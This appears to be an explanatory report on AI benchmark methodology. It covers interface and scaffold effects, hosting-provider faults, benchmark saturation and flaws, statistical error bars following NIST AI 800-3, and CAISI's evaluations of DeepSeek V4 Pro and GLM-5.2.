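An evaluator's software reaches a model through a programming interface, or API. Most companies offer one that is compatible with OpenAI's Chat Completions, so an evaluator can write the connection once and use it for nearly every model. But using this interface can lower a model's score. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and Chat Completions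 on tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. This self-reported difference is far larger than any Epoch saw from changing prompts or temperature.

A later dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows how an interface can lower a score so much. The benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model wrote to about a sixth.

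### Hosting provider

Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and Epoch considers faults at these providers the biggest source of errors in evaluations. It ran five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through various providers, four times each, and found differences for all five. (OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, paid for the runs on its platform.) The faults were mundane:

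- Some providers rejected requests because the evaluator had sent too many in a short time.
- Some returned empty or cut-off answers although the model had not reached its length limit.
- Others applied a lower limit than they advertised. Some limits were too low for the test: gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the right reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.
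- A few answers took longer than ten minutes and timed out, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it hit the limit.

Epoch tried each question up to three times and then counted an error as a wrong answer. This exaggerates the effect on published scores, because Epoch normally repeats failed requests until they succeed for its public results. But an evaluator who doesn't check for errors would publish scores close to the lower figures.

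Hosting problems are worst for new models. In Epoch's runs, providers were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, which was then new, than the older Qwen3. Each provider has to fit a new model into its own software, and may start with an outdated conversation template or a bug from the developer's reference code. Providers fix these faults over the following weeks or months, but readers want scores on the day of release, so independent evaluators do much of their work when hosting is least reliable.

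The developer's own service could act as a reference, but it often has weaker data security guarantees, which is a serious drawback for a private benchmark. Epoch's staff instead try to reproduce known scores on several providers before they trust one. An evaluator with enough hardware can avoid providers by hosting the model itself, as CAISI does.

### One standard scaffold or the best available

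Because the scaffold matters so much, an evaluator has to decide whether to use the same one for every model. A standard scaffold makes scores easier to compare, since a difference can't come from one company's better software. It is also easier to reproduce than a commercial product. And evaluators who tune a scaffold separately for each model may tune it to the test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, used the same plain command-line scaffold for every model in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

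The argument for testing a model with the best available product is that people will use that product. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a job or carry out an attack cares little about how it performs with tools nobody would choose. OpenAI made a similar argument about ARC-AGI-3, saying that its models train with their earlier reasoning available and run that way in its products. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

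GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the scaffold. In September 2026, its best score was 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a second scaffold that used OpenAI's own memory features, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. At low reasoning effort, the two scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the scores from the two scaffolds as answers to different questions, and the foundation now publishes both, clearly labelled.

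That seems the right policy when an evaluator can afford it. Epoch has moved in the same direction by adding results from Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, to those from its standard SWE-bench scaffold. An evaluator who can pay for only one should choose according to the purpose of the evaluation. A test for dangerous abilities needs the highest score that a capable user could get, and 62.7% would have been a poor guide to what Astra could do. For a ranking, a common scaffold is better, although it is never perfectly neutral, because a scaffold that discards earlier reasoning puts models that rely on that reasoning at a disadvantage.

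### When a benchmark wears out

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, eleven days after Epoch's overhaul. The company had created it in 2024 by having experts remove faulty problems from an older set. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

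OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. In one, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. Other tests check for features that nobody had asked for. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated in an earlier review. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve by legitimate means.

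OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark over up to 15 rounds. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some issues. A model that has memorized the fix may also be able to supply the function name that the description leaves out, so contamination helps most on the problems with unfair tests. A higher score may then just reflect more exposure to the answers.

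OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scores on its 731 public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that it audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real software projects, whose tests were meant to check one particular change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

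Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 have risen since Epoch added this set of 50 research-level problems to its mathematics benchmark in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, often condensing weeks of research into one question with an answer that a computer can check. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

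By then, errors in the benchmark itself had become a problem. henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI found more of them than expected, and that Epoch had two AI models screen the problems before mathematicians checked each one. The revised version of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 had been marking correct answers wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the old version.

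Scores on the new version were much higher from the start. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems Epoch keeps private, and it solved the last problem no model had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Some of the rise from 5% comes from the repair, but most of it must be real progress, because the repair touched fewer than half the problems.

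OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to many of its problems, so its models' scores could be inflated. On the old Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that Epoch had kept from OpenAI, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant.

A saturated benchmark still has some uses. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, estimates that GPQA Diamond lasted about two years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists six recent models that score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, a spread of about seven questions, which is too small to rank them. The benchmark is still an easy way to check that a new model is connected properly, since a score of 80% would now suggest a fault in the set-up. In a conversation that Epoch AI published, Burnham argues that even a test that models saturate on release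 is informative, because it establishes what they can do. That is less helpful for safety testing, where an evaluator may need to show what a model can't do.

For new benchmarks, Burnham suggests releasing a few hard items early and abandoning the project if models solve them. His colleague Tom Adamczewski prefers tasks that evaluators can keep making harder. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. The programs range from tiny utilities to some with about 100,000 lines of code. Models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark's release.

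*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes Epoch's latest mathematics test, which consists of 68 conjectures selected from the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. All were unsolved when the test was made. The model can spend $300 on each problem, trying to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Scoring therefore doesn't need an answer key, which had failed so often in FrontierMath, but someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best of the five AI systems in the first round, solving two problems.

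## Error bars for benchmark scores: NIST's analysis of 22 models

Even if two evaluators use the same prompt, scaffold and hardware, their scores can differ by chance. A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and a model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Running the benchmark again reduces only the uncertainty from the model's varying answers, because every run uses the same questions.

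### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model has a probability *x* of answering a given question correctly, close to 1 for easy questions and close to 0 for hard ones. The variance of *x* from one question to the next is the between-question variance. On any one question, the score has a variance of *x*(1 − *x*) from run to run, and the average of that figure over all questions is the within-question variance. If *p* is the model's average score and E stands for an average over questions, then

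*p*(1 − *p*) = Var(*x*) + E[*x*(1 − *x*)].

The first term on the right equals E[*x*²] − *p*² and the second equals *p* − E[*x*²], so E[*x*²] cancels and they sum to *p*(1 − *p*). The usual standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), therefore accounts for both sources of randomness in a single run.

With *K* runs per question, averaging divides only the within-question part by *K*. The standard error becomes

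√((Var(*x*) + E[*x*(1 − *x*)]/*K*) / *n*).

For example, a benchmark of 198 questions could have a between-question variance of 0.11 and a within-question variance of 0.05. Their sum, 0.16, corresponds to a score of 80%.

| Runs per question | Variance per question | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.12 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.11 | 2.4 |

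Running the 198 questions four more times costs four times as much as the first run and reduces the standard error by only 0.3 points. One answer to each of 990 different questions would have reduced it to 1.3 points. Treating the five answers to each of the 198 questions as 990 independent results also gives 1.3, but the true standard error is about twice that.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a rule for when to stop adding runs: once the within-question variance divided by the number of runs, *K*, is much smaller than the between-question variance, further runs barely reduce the standard error. In the example, five runs bring the within-question term down to 0.01, an eleventh of the between-question variance, and the standard error is then within 5% of its minimum. Other benchmarks need more runs. If the probabilities *x* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the within-question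 variance is 1/6 and the between-question variance is 1/12, so it takes 20 runs to get within 5%.

Evaluators rarely know these variances in advance. For Inspect Evals, Abbas and colleagues describe estimating them by running 100 random questions ten times each and then applying Miller's rule. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, so within-question variance would contribute less than one point to the standard error even in the worst case. The 3 points of uncertainty around Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 55% score must therefore come almost entirely from the benchmark having only 198 questions.

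Miller advises against saving compute by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick its most likely next word. Consider true-or-false questions that a model gets right with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it gets a question right whenever that probability is above one half and wrong otherwise. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can't reduce it.

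Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make an agent's runs identical. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperatures, with ten runs for each combination. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not reliably narrow the gap. It could also lower scores. On one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

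### Comparing two models

Most readers want to know whether one model is better than another. If an evaluator has only two average scores, the standard error of their difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²).

This is the unpaired formula. If both models answered the same questions and the evaluator kept the individual results, the paired formula is usually better. It uses the difference *d* on each question, which is +1 if only model A was right, −1 if only model B was right, and 0 if they did equally well:

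√(Var(*d*) / *n*).

Suppose that models A and B both answer the same 137 of 198 questions correctly and both fail the same 33. Model A alone gets 21 right, and model B alone gets 7. Model A then scores 79.8% and model B 72.7%, a difference of 7.1 points. The unpaired standard error is 4.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 15.4 and includes zero. The paired standard error is 2.6 points, so the interval runs from 1.9 to 12.2 and excludes zero, which makes model A significantly better. Both tests use the same answers, but the unpaired formula ignores that the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so it counts differences in question difficulty as noise.

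Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. If both models have the variances from the earlier example, and their chances of success across the questions have a correlation of 0.9, most of the between-question variance cancels out of the difference. The two models' within-question variances add up. The standard error of the difference is then 2.5 points with one run, 1.5 with five and 1.1 with unlimited runs. For a close comparison, an evaluator should therefore do more than the few runs that would be enough for a single score.

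Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern in data on more than 100,000 pairs of models, where within-question noise typically makes up most of the noise in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test on single runs can detect a difference between two models that score around 50% only if it is at least 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's rule of thumb for readers without question-level results is that the paired standard error for single runs is about as large as the standard error of one model's score.

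An evaluator can work out before a test whether it is worth running. Miller does this for 198 questions, requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Under his assumptions, the smallest detectable difference falls from 13.2 points with one run per model to 7.5 with ten. He uses a between-question variance of 1/9, but his assumptions imply 1/12, which gives 12.8 and 6.8 points. Either way, a test of this size can't reliably distinguish models 3 points apart.

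The results of such calculations depend on which sources of uncertainty they include. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the power analysis by Bjarnason and his co-authors found that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. These numbers match a calculation that includes only a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. A developer can use them to plan how to establish a gain on those 500 tasks, but not to determine whether the gain would carry over to other tasks.

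### Two kinds of accuracy in NIST AI 800-3

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) analyses results from 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam-style questions in many languages). NIST published it in February 2026 as report AI 800-3, produced by CAISI and the agency's Information Technology Laboratory.

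NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on exactly the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (how well it would do on all questions of that kind). The best estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, only within-question variance matters. In the example with 198 questions, five runs give a standard error of 0.7 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.5 points for generalized accuracy.

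An engineer checking a port against the 5% rule needs benchmark accuracy, since the port and the original contain the same questions. A claim that a model is good at graduate-level science concerns generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary, shows that the choice of measure can change a conclusion, since some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

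### The generalized linear mixed model

The report's main proposal is to analyse scores with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*,

where *p* is the probability that a particular model answers a particular question correctly, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. It can take any value, so no combination of ability and difficulty produces a probability below 0 or above 1. The method is called "mixed" because it handles the two terms on the right differently. It estimates a fixed ability for each model, but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. (Item response theory, used in educational testing, starts from the same kind of formula.)

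A model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of answering a question of average difficulty (*d* = 0) correctly. Its chance is 35% on a hard question with *d* = 2 and 97% on an easy one with *d* = −2. The analyst averages these chances over the whole bell curve of difficulty to get generalized accuracy. If the curve has a standard deviation of 2, the result is about 70%, lower than the 80% for an average question, because the model's chance falls more on hard questions than it rises on easy ones.

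On GPQA Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages. Averaging over several runs narrowed the intervals somewhat, and the mixed model narrowed them further. This extra precision comes from the mixed model's added assumptions, so it is real only if they are roughly true.

The estimated difficulties show that chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels, which ranged from hard undergraduate level to expert level, had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and for models, or perhaps the labels were never accurate. An evaluator can also use the estimates to look for faulty items, since a question that strong models keep failing may have a wrong answer key. This would be an easy first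 check for benchmarks like FrontierMath.

The method also separates variance between questions from variance between runs on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were fairly consistent between runs, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic task, the questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models were more likely to change their answers between runs. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task, and extra questions would help more on the table task.

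The difference also matters to the model's users. They can avoid giving an agent the fifth of its tasks that it always fails, but they can't trust it with any task if it fails a different fifth each time. Princeton University researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement for this reason in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which responds to a companion guide to running benchmarks. They had run each task five times in a study of 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

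### When the statistical model is wrong

The simple formula assumes that each question's difficulty is independent of the others, which isn't true of many benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic, for example, generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates, and a model that can solve one variant can usually solve the rest. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from it. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants from each of ten templates. In the second case, the ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as narrow, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

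An analyst can add a term for the template or use Miller's clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller's correction tripled the standard error. But the correction needs enough groups. With ten templates, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from separate pilot data and widening the intervals accordingly.

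The simple formula also assigns each question one difficulty for all models. If chemistry questions are hard for one company's models and easy for another's, no single difficulty is right for both, and the analysis will treat a systematic difference as noise. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers in education, found that simple mixed models like this one could give overly optimistic or unstable conclusions.

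Assuming a bell curve may be a smaller problem. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012) argues that getting the shape wrong may not matter, depending on what the analyst wants to estimate. But generalized accuracy is an average over that curve, so the shape is probably worth checking here, particularly if a benchmark mixes very easy questions with very hard ones.

The UK institute has its own package for fitting Bayesian versions of such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking that the computation has reached stable estimates, then comparing rival statistical models by how well they should predict new data. The second check can reveal a badly specified model even when its estimates are stable, but it only compares the models that the analyst thought of.

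Some choices in NIST's analysis require judgment as well as statistics. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all questions is 78%, close to the reasoning score because that set is larger. NIST's statistical model puts overall performance halfway between the coding and reasoning scores. Which answer is better depends on how much coding should count, which can't be determined from the data. NIST's rule for declaring two models equivalent is also doubtful. It requires one model's interval to lie entirely inside the other's, which can easily happen when one model was tested on too few questions.

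### Wrong tests and small agent suites

Error bars describe how precisely a benchmark measures something, not whether it measures what matters in practice. Even if SWE-bench Verified scores had a standard error of zero, project maintainers would still reject about half of the solutions that pass its tests. Generalized accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because it refers to more questions of the same kind, not to the work that somebody wants the model to do. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) points out that benchmark prompts are generally not a random sample of any real use, and that allowing for correlations between prompts can change the ranking of models.

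Agent suites often consist of a few dozen expensive tasks that have little in common, and the usual confidence intervals are unreliable at that size. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If an agent solves all 30 tasks in a suite, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from about 89% to 100%.

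A better interval still assumes that the 30 tasks represent some larger group. If one task is to attack a web server, another to train a small model and a third to book a flight, it is hard to say what that group would be. A mixed model can estimate how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, but the estimate will be poor with so few tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also notes that if each agent attempts each task only once, an analyst can't tell whether a particular model and scaffold are bad at a task or were just unlucky. For suites like these, evaluators should report every task separately and read the transcripts.

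Wang allows one exception to the usual demand for a large sample. If a model solves an important open problem, that single solution is enough to show that it can. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions in Epoch's Erdős test are evidence of this kind, but two are too few to rank it above the other systems.

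## Testing open-weight models for a government: CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI estimates how far Chinese AI models trail American ones using much the same formula as NIST's report, which gives each model one ability score and each question one difficulty score. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of his department, so it matters whether outsiders can check how the centre gets its numbers.

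Two evaluations from 2026 document the method. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), finished on 8 July and published on 17 July, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Beijing company Z.ai released it on 16 June.

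### Running the models on rented hardware

Because both models are open-weight, CAISI could download them and run them on its own cloud servers, using Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips (and B300 chips for GLM-5.2). It sent no questions to the developers' interfaces or to other hosting companies, which kept the private tests away from the Chinese developers and avoided the provider faults that Epoch AI found. However, CAISI had to get the set-up right itself.

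CAISI first had to choose which version of GLM-5.2 to test. The 8-bit version (FP8) needs about half the memory of the 16-bit one because it stores each parameter less precisely. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers, so the scores should reflect the model that most users get. An evaluator looking for the highest score would also test the 16-bit version, in case the lower precision reduces performance.

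CAISI followed the developers' recommendations for settings such as the temperature and the maximum answer length, with reasoning effort at its maximum. It then looked for mistakes by rerunning tests for which the developers had published scores. It reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, and Z.ai's results on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition.

This check would catch a badly broken set-up. But at these scores GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about two points, so a fault that lowers a model's score by two or three points could go unnoticed. Both tests also use plain questions and answers, so a fault in the software that turns a model's output into tool calls wouldn't affect them. It would, however, lower scores on agent tasks, where the Chinese models were furthest behind. CAISI reports no similar check on an agent benchmark.

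GLM-5.2's mathematics scores depended on the prompt. Z.ai supplies one that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Without it, CAISI got scores 5 to 10% lower. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five models in CAISI's report on any of the three mathematics tests. Epoch AI had found that prompts hardly matter for reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. On the mathematics tests, the scorer has to find a free-form answer, so the fixed format may help the scorer as much as the model.

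The mathematics scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 are the same in both reports, so CAISI apparently used the special prompt only for GLM-5.2. That makes the comparison slightly uneven, but using a single prompt for every model would have understated GLM-5.2's ability.

### Assembling the suite

The main results table in each report lists nine benchmarks, which CAISI obtained in several ways. GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified are established public tests. For FrontierScience, a set of science problems from OpenAI, CAISI used the Inspect Evals port and ran only the olympiad questions, with a second model grading the answers. It built other benchmarks from existing material. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a platform developed at Arizona State University, and three mathematics sets come from high school competitions.

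CAISI itself ported ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, to Inspect. The benchmark contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It can capture up to 16 flags per vulnerability, for results ranging from causing a crash to running arbitrary code, and its score is the share of flags it captures.

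CAISI tuned its scaffold to match the official one but does not compare scores from the two. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, in CAISI's July report on the model. It scored 24% in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later.

PortBench is CAISI's own test, and CAISI doesn't publish its tasks. An agent gets a working command-line tool and has to rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. The May suite also included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used the "semi-private" part, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

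The main results, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 (partly estimated) | 39 |
| ExploitBench | 41 | – | – | 21 |
| PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
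| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |

The Chinese models were close to the American ones in science and mathematics, and DeepSeek V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics sets. The Chinese models were far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, and DeepSeek V4 was also far behind on ARC-AGI-2.

Some of the standard errors in the July report look too small for general claims about ability. On PUMaC 2024, a set of 55 mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% with a standard error of 1.4 points. The usual formula gives 2.8 points for 55 answers and 1.4 for 220, so CAISI probably ran the set four times and counted every answer as independent. Miller's analysis implies that this understates the uncertainty about how GLM-5.2 would score on other problems of the same kind.

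### Weighted tokens

Most of the agents ran in Inspect's standard loop until they solved the task or used up their budget. CAISI counts this budget in weighted tokens. Output counts in full, unique input (text the model has not read before) counts at 23%, and total input, which includes every rereading, counts at 2%:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and receives 400,000 tokens of instructions, files and command output. It calls the model 80 times while the conversation grows steadily to 500,000 tokens. It then reads about 250,000 tokens per call, or 20 million in total, and uses

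100,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 592,000 weighted tokens.

This is over the 500,000 budget for SWE-bench Verified but under the 1 million budget for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. Two thirds of the total is input, most of which the model has read before. An agent that works in many small steps therefore uses up its budget sooner than one that does the same work in a few large steps.

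The weights roughly follow American prices. For GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, new input costs 17% as much as output and cached input about 2% as much. For DeepSeek V4, new input costs 50% as much as output and cached input 0.4%, so the same weighted budget is worth a different amount of money on each model.

Epoch AI's limits for SWE-bench Verified would have let the agent in the example finish. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget.

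### One ability score for each model

To combine the benchmarks into a single number, CAISI uses the one-parameter version of item response theory, which is the simple formula from NIST's report with different letters. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by *e*, or about 2.7.

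For the May report, CAISI fitted abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older tests that it no longer runs on new models. The models didn't all need to take the same tests. If strong models failed a task that weak ones never attempted, the fit still assigns it a high difficulty, and a new model that solves it gets credit accordingly.

CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and, within a domain, to each benchmark. Without this weighting, a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would count far more than one with 30. Among the nine current benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each get a fifth of the weight, because each is alone in its domain, and PortBench gets a tenth. These three tests, on which DeepSeek V4 did worst compared with the American models, therefore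 make up half the total.

Item response theory can also estimate missing scores. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges and estimated that it would score 32% on the full set. Suppose the model's ability is 0 and it skipped three challenges with difficulties of −1, 1 and 2, estimated from other models' results. The formula puts its chances of solving them at 73%, 27% and 12%, so its expected score on the three is about 37%.

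The estimate is reasonable if the model is about as good at hacking as its ability score implies. It will be too high if strong results in mathematics raised that score, or too low if weak results on ARC-AGI-2 lowered it. The July report repeats the 32% without a standard error.

### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where 400 points correspond to a factor of 10 in the odds. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800. The odds ratio is

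10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14.

Each score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about 420 to 500 points, or a factor of 11 to 18.

The percentage-point gap produced by such a factor depends on how often DeepSeek V4 solves the task. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 solves it 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, and if DeepSeek V4 solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 99% of the time.

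The average scores give an odds ratio well below 14 on every benchmark in the table except OTIS-AIME 2025, where GPT-5.5's perfect score makes its odds infinite. On PortBench, for example, scores of 78% and 44% give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. An average includes tasks that are easy or hard for both models, so it understates the difference on the tasks in between.

### Testing the eight-month estimate

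According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. But CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Sampling error explains little of this disagreement. If GPT-5 had about 800 points, as the comparison implies, the American frontier gained 460 points in roughly eight months, or 58 a month. At that rate, the 28 points of uncertainty in DeepSeek V4's score equal about half a month of progress.

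The choice of benchmarks matters more. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking from December 2025, CAISI published scores for GPT-5 on four benchmarks that it later used for DeepSeek V4:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.9 | 90 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 97 |

DeepSeek V4 did better on all four, though CAISI may have changed some settings in between. The two models ended up level, so GPT-5 must have been ahead on other tests, most likely among PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2. Readers can't check this from the results table for DeepSeek V4, which doesn't include GPT-5.

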